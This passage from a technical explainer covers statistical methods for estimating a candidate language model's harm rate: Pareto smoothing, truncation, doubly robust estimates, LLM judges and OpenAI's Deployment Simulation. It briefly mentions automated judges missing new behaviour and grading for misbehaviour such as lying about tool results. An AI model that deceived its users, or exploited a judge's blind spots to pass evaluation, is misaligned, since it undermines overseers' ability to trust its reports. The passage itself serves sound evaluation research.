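The constant $c$ cancels, leaving a generalized Pareto distribution with tail index $k$ and scale $\sigma = ku$. A higher threshold stretches the curve but doesn't change $k$, so the developer can use the many moderately large weights in a log to estimate how the rare, very large ones behave. Other distributions only approach this shape as the threshold rises.

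By the same formula, weights above $u$ exceed it by an average of $ku/(1-k)$, which is $u$ at $k = 0.5$, about $2.3u$ at $k = 0.7$ and $9u$ at $k = 0.9$. A cap at $u$ removes all of this excess. Pareto smoothing adds back an estimate of it, which is why Simpson, Vehtari and colleagues, in *Everything I Know About Importance Sampling*, describe the method as truncation with an adaptive threshold and a bias correction.

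### The algorithm

For a log of $n$ records, the procedure in the 2024 version of the method has five steps.

1. **Select the tail.** Sort the weights and take the $M$ largest, where $M$ is the smaller of $0.2n$ and $3\sqrt{n}$, rounded down. This gives 20 weights for a log of 100 records, 94 for 1,000 and 300 for 10,000. The threshold $u$ is the largest weight outside the tail.
2. **Fit the curve.** Estimate $k$ and $\sigma$ from the $M$ excesses over $u$, using a fast approximate Bayesian method that Zhang and Stephens published in 2009. Then pull the estimate of $k$ towards 0.5, as if the tail had ten extra observations with that index: $\hat k = (M\hat k_{\text{fit}} + 10 \times 0.5)/(M+10)$. This matters for small logs and has little effect on large ones.
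3. **Replace the weights.** Number the weights in the tail from 1 (the smallest) to $M$. Weight number $z$ takes the value of the fitted curve at the quantile $p_z = (z-0.5)/M$, which is
$$\tilde w_z = u + \hat\sigma\,\frac{(1-p_z)^{-\hat k}-1}{\hat k}$$
4. **Cap the result.** Reduce any new value that exceeds the largest raw weight to that weight.
5. **Check the index.** Issue a warning if $\hat k$ exceeds the smaller of $1 - 1/\log_{10} n$ and 0.7.

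The developer then calculates the estimate as usual, normally in its self-normalised form. Smoothing leaves each record's outcome unchanged and affects only how much it counts.

The choice of $M$ is a compromise, because a short tail makes the fit noisy and a long one includes ordinary weights that don't follow the Pareto curve. Vehtari and colleagues based the rule on simulations and found that the results depended little on its exact form.

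The values in step 3 approximate the expected order statistics of the fitted distribution, which are the average sizes of the smallest of $M$ draws, the second smallest, and so on. In a heavy-tailed sample, the largest weight varies greatly from one log to the next. Its expected value under the fit is much more stable because it depends on the whole tail through $\hat k$ and $\hat\sigma$.

Step 4 is for weights with an upper bound. As the log grows, the largest weights cluster just below the bound, and without this step the fitted curve might produce values above it.

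### A small example of the replacement

A log of 25 records is too small for real use but keeps the arithmetic short. The tail has five weights, because $0.2 \times 25 = 5$. Suppose the threshold $u$ is 2, the fit gives $\hat k = 0.6$ and $\hat\sigma = 0.9$, and the 20 weights outside the tail add up to 6. The largest weight then becomes

$$2 + \frac{0.9}{0.6}\left(0.1^{-0.6} - 1\right) = 2 + 1.5 \times 2.98 = 6.47$$

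| Position in the tail | Quantile of the fitted curve | Raw weight | Smoothed weight | Weight truncated at $\sqrt{25} = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.36 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.59 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 10 | 6.47 | 5 |

If only the record with the largest weight is harmful, the self-normalised estimate of the harm rate is 37% with raw weights, 28% with smoothed weights and 23% with truncated ones.

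Smoothing raises the second weight slightly, from 2.3 to 2.36. Unlike truncation, it therefore gives no guarantee about the direction of the bias.

This log would also trigger the warning. For 25 records the threshold is 0.28, well below the $\hat k$ of 0.6.

### How the warning threshold works

The threshold rises with the number of records, from 0.5 for 100 to 0.67 for 1,000, and is capped at 0.7 for logs of more than about 2,000.

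The part that depends on $n$ checks whether the log is large enough. When $k$ is well above 0.5, the typical error of the smoothed estimate shrinks in proportion to $n^{k-1}$. Setting this equal to 0.1 and solving for $n$ gives the minimum number of records:

$$n = 10^{1/(1-k)}$$

Solving for $k$ instead gives the highest index that a log of $n$ records can support, $1 - 1/\log_{10} n$. Vehtari and colleagues also derive a rough effective sample size, $n/10^{k/(1-k)}$, which they describe as optimistic.

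| Tail index | Records needed | Effective sample size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | about 320 | about 320 |
| 0.7 | about 2,200 | about 46 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | less than 1 |

A log of 10,000 records with $\hat k = 0.7$ just passes the check, yet it may give only as much precision as about 46 direct observations. The check is therefore a minimum standard, and passing it doesn't mean the estimate is precise enough for a particular decision.

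*Pareto-khat diagnostics*, Vehtari's guide to the software, gives an example with 400 draws, for which the $\hat k$ threshold is 0.62. One variable has a $\hat k$ of about 0.64, and the software reports that this variable would need more than 560 draws.

The fixed limit of 0.7 concerns bias. After smoothing, the developer can calculate a standard error, an estimate of how much the result would scatter from log to log:

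$$\widehat{\text{se}} = \sqrt{\sum_i \bar w_i^2\,(y_i-\hat V)^2}$$

Here $\bar w_i$ is the smoothed weight divided by the sum of all the smoothed weights, and $\hat V$ is the self-normalised estimate. The formula measures scatter, not bias. When the index is below 0.7, most of the error is scatter, so the standard error is a fair approximation of the total error. Above 0.7, bias dominates however large the log is, and the standard error is too small. With 100,000 records and an index of 0.75, the estimate could still be accurate, but the developer would have no good way to tell how accurate.

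Neither part uses the more familiar limit of $k = 0.5$, above which the raw weights have infinite variance. Vehtari and colleagues consider that limit unnecessarily strict, because the smoothed estimate has finite variance for any $k$ below 1. With a finite log, there is also no abrupt change at 0.5. Halving the error takes 4 times as many records for a light tail, about 5 times as many at $k = 0.5$, and about 10 times as many at $k = 0.7$.

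The form of the rule has some independent support. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in 2018 that a plain weighted average needs roughly $e^{D}$ records, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the target distribution is from the one that produced the records. For weights with a Pareto tail, the logarithm of that number grows like $1/(1-k)$ as $k$ approaches 1, as in the formula above. The number 10 has weaker support. Vehtari and colleagues call it an ad hoc choice, based on a target error of 10% and on their simulations.

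That error target is also relative to the scale of the weights, which average one. A developer who wants to tell a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% needs errors far smaller than 0.1.

### A tail index for each outcome

The usual $\hat k$ describes only the weights, but an estimate also depends on the outcomes. Vehtari and colleagues therefore define an outcome-specific index, $\hat k_h$, which they fit to the products of weight and outcome. If outcomes can be negative, they fit both tails and keep the larger index. They use the products only for this check and advise against smoothing them, because smoothing the numerator and denominator separately adds bias.

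The two indices can differ widely when the outcome has no upper limit. In one test, the index was about 0.67 for the weights alone, 0.79 when the outcome was the value drawn, and 0.93 when it was the square of that value. The same draws could therefore give a reliable estimate of the total weight but not of the average square. A developer could run into this problem when estimating the average cost or length of a candidate's responses.

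For a harm label, the product of label and weight is zero for a harmless response and equal to the weight for a harmful one, so its true tail can't be heavier than that of the weights. A high $\hat k$ for the weights still matters, because the self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of all the weights. Vehtari and colleagues found that the larger of the two $\hat k$ values, one for the product and one for the weights, indicates how the whole estimate performs.

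A rare harm also makes $\hat k_h$ hard to calculate. If a log of 10,000 records contains 20 harmful responses, only 20 of the 300 products in the tail are above zero.

### Bounded weights in many dimensions

Vehtari and colleagues also tested $\hat k$ on weights that have an upper bound, as a language model's do. Their target was a normal distribution with up to 1,024 dimensions, and they took the 10,000 draws from a Student-t distribution. The Student-t's heavier tails guarantee that the weights are bounded and so have finite variance.

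The method works well with few dimensions. At 128 dimensions, only a few of the 10,000 draws have weights noticeably above zero. At 512, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many draws. At 1,024, the upper bound on the weights is about $2 \times 10^{77}$, and the largest weight in the sample is far below it. The sample looks like one from an unbounded distribution, and $\hat k$ rises above 0.7 and eventually above 1.

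Simpson and colleagues give another example with bounded weights, originally from the physicist David MacKay. In 100 dimensions, the largest weight is about 1.4 million times the average.

Because $\hat k$ describes a sample, it can change as the log grows. When Vehtari and colleagues tested one pair of Student-t distributions, $\hat k$ was 0.64 with 100 draws but fell to −0.28 in a much larger sample, which reached the bound on the weights. A developer should therefore calculate $\hat k$ on the log that produces the estimate, not on a smaller pilot. A small sample can also give a low $\hat k$ when the tail is heavy, though Vehtari and colleagues had seen this only in very small samples.

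### Comparisons with raw and truncated weights

In the main published comparison, Vehtari and colleagues used an exponential target with rate 1 and took draws from exponential distributions with rates $\theta$ of 1.3, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The tail index is exactly $1 - 1/\theta$, so it ranges from 0.23 to 0.9 across the six cases. For sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, they ran 1,000 simulations and estimated the average weight, the target's mean and its mean square. They compared the methods by root mean squared error.

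Smoothed weights beat raw weights in every case. They also beat truncated weights, except at a rate of 2 with intermediate sample sizes, where truncation was slightly better. This was the only example found in which truncation won.

The exception arises because the index $k$ is 0.5 at a rate of 2, so Ionides's best threshold, which grows in proportion to $n^k$, matches the square-root rule. For heavier tails, the square-root rule truncates the weights too much. At $k = 0.7$, halving the error takes about 25 times as many records with that rule and about 10 times as many with smoothing.

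The largest smoothed weight also grows in proportion to $n^k$. Pareto smoothing thus comes close to the best truncation threshold without the developer having to know $k$ in advance. Much of its advantage in these tests comes from adapting to the tail, and a truncation rule that adapted equally well would probably narrow the gap.

At a rate of 3, where $k$ is about 0.67, the methods divided the error differently:

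- Raw weights had the lowest bias and by far the highest variance.
- Truncated weights had the highest bias.
- Smoothed weights had less bias than truncated weights but slightly more variance.

Truncation and smoothing had similar total errors until $k$ reached about 0.65, but the standard error for truncated weights became too small once $k$ passed 0.5, because bias already dominated. The standard error for smoothed weights remained useful up to about 0.7. Smoothing therefore helps a developer who reports a standard error with the estimate more than one who reports the estimate alone.

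The exponential example favours Pareto smoothing because all the weights follow a Pareto distribution exactly. Vehtari and colleagues also tested pairs of normal and Student-t distributions, where the fit is only approximate. Smoothing had the lowest error in almost all the one-dimensional cases and in all five cases with 16 or 32 dimensions.

Truncation sometimes failed badly in the higher-dimensional tests. The researchers treated the probabilities as known only up to a constant, so they set the threshold at $\sqrt{n}$ times the average weight in the sample. One enormous weight raised that average, and with it the threshold, so other large weights were left uncut. A language-model developer who can calculate both models' probabilities can avoid this problem by setting the threshold at $\sqrt{n}$, because the weights should average one.

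### Tests by others and on real data

The designers of Pareto smoothing ran all of these comparisons. Other researchers tested it in sequential Monte Carlo, which reaches a difficult target through a series of intermediate distributions and reweights its samples at each one. Their paper, *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, concludes that smoothing brings only minimal benefits there, because the intermediate steps already remove most of the variance.

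It also compares methods that need little computation on models of exchange rates, of predators and prey, and of a fluctuating animal population. Truncation came closer to the reference answer than both smoothing methods for seven of the three models' ten parameters. It had more resampling steps than they did in the exchange-rate model, which may have helped it, but it had fewer in the other two models and still came closer for five of their six parameters.

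This result is limited evidence about logged responses. Some of the methods in the paper smoothed the weights repeatedly, so the bias accumulated, but a developer with a single log smooths them only once.

Bayesian cross-validation is the best-tested application. Leave-one-out cross-validation measures how well a model predicts each data point when fitted to all the others. Refitting the model for every point is slow, so statisticians fit it once and reweight the result to imitate removing each point.

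Vehtari and colleagues used this method to compare two kinds of model for 105 proteins measured in 283 breast tumours. Exact refitting would have taken 125 days, but the smoothed calculation took less than a minute once the models were fitted. Each kind of model had roughly 30,000 left-out points, and $\hat k$ exceeded 0.7 for 352 points with one kind and 53 with the other. Checks against exact refitting showed that the standard errors were accurate when $\hat k$ was below 0.7 and failed when it was above. The researchers then refitted the models for the points above 0.7, which took 42 hours.

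In this application each left-out point has its own $\hat k$, so a warning identifies the few calculations to redo. A developer estimating one harm rate from one log has only one $\hat k$, so a warning means the whole estimate may be unreliable.

**Treatment-effect weighting** is closer to the problem of logged decisions. A medical record contains a patient's characteristics, treatment and result, and researchers weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of receiving that treatment. *Differentiable Pareto-Smoothed Weighting for High-Dimensional Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (Chikahara and Ushiyama, 2024) estimates how effects differ between individuals. Standard Pareto smoothing ranks the weights, and a neural network can't be trained through that step, so Chikahara and Ushiyama replace the ranking with a smooth approximation. They report better results than existing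 methods, including traditional weighting schemes. They also cite a 2020 study by Zhu and colleagues that used Pareto smoothing to get a stable estimate of the average effect.

These studies have limited implications for language models because they involve only two possible treatments, whereas a model chooses among an enormous number of responses. Their main difficulty is also that researchers must estimate the treatment probabilities, whereas a developer can calculate the corresponding response probabilities from the models.

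There appears to be no published test of Pareto smoothing on logs of automated decisions or on language models' responses. Researchers in off-policy evaluation know of the method, and *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) cites it. The threshold of 0.7 comes from simulated distributions and Bayesian models, and nobody seems to have checked whether it separates good estimates from bad ones when each weight is a product over hundreds of tokens.

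### The missing confidence interval

Yao and Tikhonov (2026), one of whom helped design the method, agree in *Post-stratified importance sampling* that $\hat k$ is a useful sign of whether to trust an estimate at all. But they object that it doesn't provide a calibrated statement of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval. They write that in practice analysts often ignore the uncertainty or reduce it to a warning.

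The standard error partly addresses this objection when $\hat k$ is low, but turning it into a confidence interval requires knowing how the errors are distributed. Vehtari and colleagues think the errors probably approach a normal distribution, as Ionides proved for truncated estimates, but they leave this as an open question. Their proof that the smoothed estimate converges to the true value also assumes that $k$ and $\sigma$ are fixed, whereas the developer estimates them from the log.

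Yao and Tikhonov propose a method that uses the outcomes as well as the weights. Let $m(w)$ be the average outcome among responses with weight $w$, and let $q(w)$ be the density of the weights in the log. The candidate's average outcome is then

$$V = \int_0^\infty m(w)\,w\,q(w)\,dw$$

The function $m(w)$ is the same under both AI models, so an unweighted regression on the log can estimate it. For a harm label, this regression predicts the probability of harm from the weight. A second statistical model, again with a generalized Pareto tail, estimates $q(w)$. Repeating the calculation with many plausible versions of the regression and the second statistical model gives a range for $V$.

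Yao and Tikhonov tested their method in 50-dimensional simulations taken from the earlier work on Pareto smoothing, and it generally had the lowest root mean squared error when estimating a mean. However, its range is only as reliable as the two fitted models. If a harm is rare, the log may contain hardly any harmful responses with large weights, so the regression's predictions at large weights will depend mostly on its assumptions.

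## Adding a model of the outcome so that the weights carry less

Truncation and Pareto smoothing change how much each logged record counts, but neither adds information about responses missing from the log. If the log contains no harmful responses, both methods estimate a harm rate of zero, whatever the weights are.

A third group of researchers therefore adds an outcome model, which can be a regression fitted to the log or a language model judge. The regression has to extrapolate to responses unlike those in the log, whereas the judge also draws on its own training and so may recognise a harmful reply that the old model never gave.

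### The doubly robust estimate

Suppose the developer gives the candidate $N$ contexts and collects its responses $\tilde a_j$. If $g(x,a)$ is the outcome model's prediction for response $a$ in context $x$, the direct estimate is the average prediction for these responses. Its error is the outcome model's average error on them.

The log offers a way to correct this error, because it has both a prediction and a true outcome for each record. The difference, $y_i - g(x_i,a_i)$, is the residual. Weighting the residuals estimates their average under the candidate, and adding that to the direct estimate gives the doubly robust estimate:

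$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N g(\tilde x_j,\tilde a_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w_i\,\big(y_i - g(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight the developer actually uses, which may differ from the true weight $w$. With full overlap, the average of $g$ under the candidate equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,g]$ and the true rate $V$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,r]$. Subtracting gives the bias:

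$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(g-r)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\hat w(r-g)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(\hat w-w)(r-g)\big]$$

The bias is an average of products, each the error in a weight times the error in the outcome model, so it is zero if the weights are right ($\hat w = w$) or the outcome model is right ($g = r$). *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) brought this property from statistics to logged decisions. The property requires an outcome model that doesn't depend on the records used for the correction. Wang and colleagues therefore fit the model on half the log, correct with the other half, swap the halves and average the two results.

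In the worked example, suppose a judge gives A a harm probability of 0, B a mistaken 0.04 and C 0.8. The direct estimate is $0.19 \times 0.04 + 0.01 \times 0.8 = 1.56\%$, compared with a true rate of 1%. The roughly 999 Bs in the log correct the judge's error on B almost exactly. Each C in the log now adds 0.2 percentage points instead of 1, because the direct estimate already includes most of C's harm. The corrected estimate is right on average, and its standard deviation falls from 1 percentage point to 0.2.

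Even a perfect outcome model leaves residuals when users rate the same response differently, and a large weight magnifies those residuals.

### What truncation does to the guarantee

Truncating the residual weights makes them wrong on purpose, so the estimate is no longer protected against a bad outcome model. Replacing $\hat w$ by $\min(w,\tau)$ and rearranging shows what the model then contributes. If $V_\tau$ is the average of the ordinary truncated estimate, the average of the truncated doubly robust estimate is

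$$V_\tau + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(w-\min(w,\tau))\,g\big]$$

The second term is the outcome model's prediction for the missing mass. With a threshold of 10, it adds 0.72 percentage points to the truncated estimate of 0.1%, for a total of 0.82%. The bias shrinks from −0.9 to −0.18 percentage points.

Unless the developer assumes something about the judge's accuracy, the true rate can still lie anywhere in the truncation interval, from 0.1% to 1.0%. The judge's scores determine where the estimate falls in that interval but don't narrow it. The direction of the bias is also no longer certain, because a judge that overestimates the harm of rare responses makes the estimate too high.

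Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, justified truncation by looking for weights that minimise an upper bound on the mean squared error. If the bound allows the outcome model to be wrong by any amount, the best choice is a hard cap on the weights. If the bound takes the outcome model's accuracy into account, the best choice is to replace each weight $w$ with $\lambda w/(w^2+\lambda)$. This shrinks very large weights towards zero, so the estimate relies more on the outcome model for those responses. With $\lambda = 100$, a weight of 10 becomes 5 and a weight of 100 becomes about 1.

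They tested both on nine classification datasets converted into logged decisions. Combining these with six logging policies, and outcomes with or without noise, gave 108 conditions. Without truncation or shrinkage, the raw estimate matched the best version of the doubly robust estimate in only 27 conditions, while estimates using three of the four trained outcome models did so in 85 to 90.

The better way to limit the weights depended on the outcome model. With no outcome model, the smooth formula was significantly better in 51 conditions and the cap in 21. With a model trained to fit the heavily weighted records most closely, the cap was significantly better in 55 conditions and the smooth formula in 29. These counts use the best setting of $\lambda$ in hindsight, which a developer wouldn't know.

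### Switching to the model for large weights

Even a truncated weight can multiply a noisy residual. Wang and colleagues avoid this with an estimator they call SWITCH, which uses weights up to a threshold and only the outcome model above it:

$$\hat V_{\text{SWITCH}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[w_i y_i\,\mathbf 1(w_i\le\tau) + \sum_a p_{\text{new}}(a\mid x_i)\,g(x_i,a)\,\mathbf 1(w(x_i,a)>\tau)\Big]$$

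The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A threshold of zero gives the direct estimate, and a very high one gives the raw estimate. Dropping large weights, as Bottou and colleagues do, is the special case in which the outcome model always predicts zero. A variant, SWITCH-DR, uses the doubly robust estimate below the threshold.

A language model has too many possible responses to sum over. A developer could instead sample responses from the candidate, calculate each one's weight, replace the prediction with zero unless the weight is above the threshold, and average over all the samples.

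All of the bias comes from the outcome model's errors above the threshold, where no residuals correct them. To choose $\tau$, Wang and colleagues minimise the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. For a harm label, this bound is the square of the candidate's probability of giving a response with a weight above $\tau$. The bound allows for the outcome model being completely wrong about every such response, so the weights are dropped only when the variance they add appears larger than this worst-case squared bias.

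The rule can fail when a harm is rare. In the 37% of example logs that contain no C, the weighted part of the estimate shows no variance at any threshold. The rule then picks a threshold high enough to remove the bias term, so the estimate relies on the weights for C and comes out at 0%, even if the judge recognises C perfectly.

Wang and colleagues tested SWITCH-DR on ten classification datasets, with 500 repetitions at each sample size. It did better overall than the raw, truncated, direct and doubly robust estimates, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Its advantage grew when they added noise to the outcomes. When the outcome model was poor, SWITCH-DR did about as well as the raw and doubly robust estimates. The chosen thresholds performed almost as well as the best ones in hindsight.

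### Weak overlap over many steps

The same instability appears when a system makes a series of decisions that each affect the next situation, as in a long conversation. In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, Mehrabi and Wager (2024) weight each situation by the ratio of how often the new policy reaches it to how often the old one does. Their truncated doubly robust estimator caps this ratio but not the ratio for each action.

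Earlier theory required the situation ratio to have an upper bound. Mehrabi and Wager require only that the share of situations with a ratio above $t$ falls at least as fast as $t^{-1/k}$, writing $k$ as $1/(1+\delta)$. For a record of $T$ steps and $k$ below 1/2, the error shrinks at the usual rate of $T^{-1/2}$. For $k$ above 1/2, the best threshold grows like $T^k$ and the error shrinks like $T^{k-1}$, provided the estimates of the outcomes and ratios are accurate enough. Ionides found the same rates for truncation without an outcome model. Adding an outcome model can therefore reduce the error, but when the tail is heavy it doesn't make the error shrink faster as $T$ grows. Mehrabi and Wager show that, for a broad class of such problems, no method can improve on the $T^{k-1}$ rate in the worst case.

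They compared the estimator with an untruncated version in three simulations. In one, the old policy took a certain action 20% of the time and the new policy always took it, which made the ratio for the rarest of 20 situations about 19 trillion. Across 10,000 runs at each of four record lengths from 500 to 62,500 steps, truncation gave a much lower mean squared error. Truncation also did better in a simulated queue where the ratio had no upper limit.

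All three simulations used the exact situation ratios, which a developer would have to estimate. The theory also assumes a fixed bound on the ratio for each action. If an action is a whole response from a language model, that bound can be enormous.

### Language models as judges

A judge's scores can be systematically wrong, so Landesberg and Narayan calibrate them before using them as an outcome model. They take a small set of responses with trusted labels and fit a curve that converts each score into an average label. The curve never falls as the score rises, and the method can also adjust for response length. In their tests, the trusted labels came from GPT-5.

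With raw scores, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs. With calibrated scores and an allowance for uncertainty in the calibration curve, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The weighted correction did not improve the ranking of models. Averaging the calibrated scores of the candidates' new responses ranked pairs of models correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the doubly robust estimate and 38% for the self-normalised estimate, which used only the log. Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust estimate to do best. They attribute the result to poor overlap, which made the weighted residuals mostly noise.

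### Prediction-powered inference

If the weights add only noise, the developer could leave them out and correct the judge with the plain average of its residuals. This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N g(\tilde x_j,\tilde a_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i-g(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

The method combines many of the judge's predictions with a few labels. It works well when both sets of responses come from the same model, because the labels then remove the judge's bias. When the labelled responses come from the old model, the formula is the doubly robust estimate with every weight set to one. *OTROPE* shows that its bias is the judge's average residual on the old model's responses minus its average residual on the candidate's. The judge's errors therefore cause no bias if they have the same average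 under both models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a related condition, that the residuals have the same distribution in both datasets.

In the worked example, the condition does not hold. The candidate gives B about twice as often as the old model, so the plain average removes only about half of the false alarms. The estimate averages 1.16%.

### OTROPE: matching responses by meaning

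*OTROPE*, published in September 2026, keeps the weighted residuals but replaces the probability ratios. With long responses and weak overlap, nearly all the logged ratios are close to zero, so the correction almost vanishes and the judge's bias remains. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled records and a large difference between the models, the average ratio was below 0.0006 in 95% of runs, although its expected value is 1. An occasional log with a huge ratio makes the correction enormous instead.

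The method compares responses by meaning instead. It has three steps:

1. Convert each context and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Choose non-negative weights for the labelled responses, adding up to one, that bring their weighted distribution as close as possible to that of the candidate's responses. The distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, a quantity from the theory of optimal transport.
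3. Add the weighted sum of the residuals to the judge's average score for the candidate's responses.

Because the weights are not fixed in advance, step 2 has a simple exact solution, in which each of the candidate's responses adds $1/N$ to the weight of the nearest labelled response. A labelled response that is nearest to 30 of 1,000 candidate responses gets a weight of 0.03. The published version uses a smoothed form of this matching. It needs no token probabilities, so it works with models available only through an interface that hides them.

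The method's two main assumptions are that the old model's responses cover every region of the embedding space that the candidate's responses occupy, and that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. The second assumption is doubtful for some harms, because changing one quantity in a set of instructions can make them dangerous while barely moving the embedding.

The estimate then converges to the true value, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. One part of the error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is the effective number of dimensions the embeddings fill. *OTROPE* estimates $d_0$ at 24 to 29 on real data. If $d_0$ is 24, halving that part of the bound takes about 17 million times as many labelled responses. Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound.

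The main tests estimated how often people would prefer a model's response to an opponent's. In the Chatbot Arena test, 1,600 labelled responses came from Koala-13B, an early open model, and the candidates were GPT-4, with a true win rate of 75.5%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 60.7%. In the RewardBench 2 test, the labelled responses came from three open models and the candidate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a win rate of 84.3%. The judge combined the votes of five small language models. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

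| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted outcomes, no judge | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust | 13.0 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 12.4 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| *OTROPE* | 2.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| A single large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |

Token probabilities weren't available, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate the ratios. These results therefore don't show how exact importance weights would have performed.

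Overlap also partly explains the pattern. On Chatbot Arena, the candidates' responses were about as close to the old model's as to one another. On RewardBench 2, 94% of the candidate's responses were more than twice as far from the nearest labelled response as from the nearest other candidate response, and the error was much larger. Even an error of 1.3 points is too large to judge whether a harm rate is below 1%.

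In simulations where the centre of the response distribution moved, *OTROPE* had the lowest error at every sample size. With 1,000 labelled records and a moderate shift, its average error was 1.0, compared with 4.0 for prediction-powered inference and 6.4 for the doubly robust estimate. But the researchers built the embedding from the exact features that determined the outcome, and a real embedding may not capture those features. When only the spread of the responses changed, prediction-powered inference did slightly better than *OTROPE*.

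### When the judge is wrong about new behaviour

The main objection to all these methods is that developers calibrate the judge on the old model's responses but most need it to be accurate on the candidate's new behaviour. Li (2026) tested this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* with coding agents, whose true success can be checked by running software tests. Three language-model judges assessed 20 pairs of agent versions on 250 tasks.

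Li's correction uses the judge's error rates on the old version. If the judge approves a share $q$ of the new version's outputs, the estimated success rate is $(q-f)/J$. Here $f$ is the share of the old version's failures that the judge approved, and $J$ is the share of its successes that the judge approved, minus $f$. If the judge's error rates change so that it approves an extra share $d$ of the new outputs, the estimate is wrong by $d/J$. For example, if $J = 0.4$ and $d$ is 4 percentage points, the estimate is wrong by 10 percentage points.

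Using the old version's calibration raised the average error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of this may be sampling noise, which the division by $J$ also magnifies. But Li found that the judges approved failed patches more often when the agent was more capable, and this held for a second family of agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise finds that even moderate differences between models in a judge's errors can distort estimates, especially comparisons.

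Supporters of the doubly robust estimate reply that it doesn't need the judge's errors to stay the same, because the weighted residuals correct them. The table shows how well this correction works in the worked example, both for the judge used so far and for one that misses C completely. The standard deviations are in percentage points and exclude the scatter from sampling the candidate's responses.

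| Method | Judge gives C 0.8: average | Standard deviation | Judge gives C 0: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 1.56% | 0 | 0.76% | 0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.16% | 0.01 | 0.37% | 0.02 |
| Doubly robust, full weights | 1.00% | 0.20 | 1.00% | 1.00 |
| Doubly robust, weights capped at 10 | 0.82% | 0.03 | 0.10% | 0.10 |
| SWITCH, threshold 10 | 0.80% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

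With full weights, the estimate is right on average for both judges. But if the judge misses C, the correction depends entirely on the few Cs in the log, and the estimate is as noisy as the raw one. Limiting the weights removes that noise along with most of the correction. The reply therefore succeeds only when the old model's log has enough examples of the new behaviour.

A stronger reply is to check the judge on the candidate's own responses. Landesberg and Narayan label a small sample of each candidate's responses and test whether the average residual is zero. The calibration passed for a clone of the old model, a stronger model and one with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful model, whose average residual was −0.31. This check is much less likely to catch a rare harm. If the candidate gives C in 1% of its responses, a sample of 100 will contain no C 37% of the time,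 so a judge that misses C could pass.

Li also recommends labelling the new version's outputs. With 80 labelled tasks, Li found that adding the judge narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

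## Regenerating responses instead of reweighting old ones

A developer with access to the candidate model can replay the logged prompts through it and grade the new responses. The estimated harm rate is then the plain average of those grades, with no importance weights.

In the worked example, replaying the 10,000 logged contexts would produce about 100 harmful responses instead of one. The standard deviation of the estimated rate would be 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1 percentage point for the raw estimate. Replay also doesn't need the two models' responses to overlap, because it can produce responses the old model would never give.

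However, the developer has to generate and grade the new responses, and the logged outcomes go unused. Replay is the direct estimate from the previous section with the grader's label used as the outcome, so it is only as accurate as the grader.

### The five steps of Deployment Simulation

The largest published test of replay is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists it among the company's current methods. Williams and colleagues divide it into five steps:

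1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Generate the candidate's next response in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and measure how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
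5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the candidate's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

The comparison in step 5 covers whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. It can't reveal an error that the grader makes equally often before and after release.

### The test on four releases

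Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business, API and coding traffic, and conversations with file attachments. A GPT-5 model graded each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

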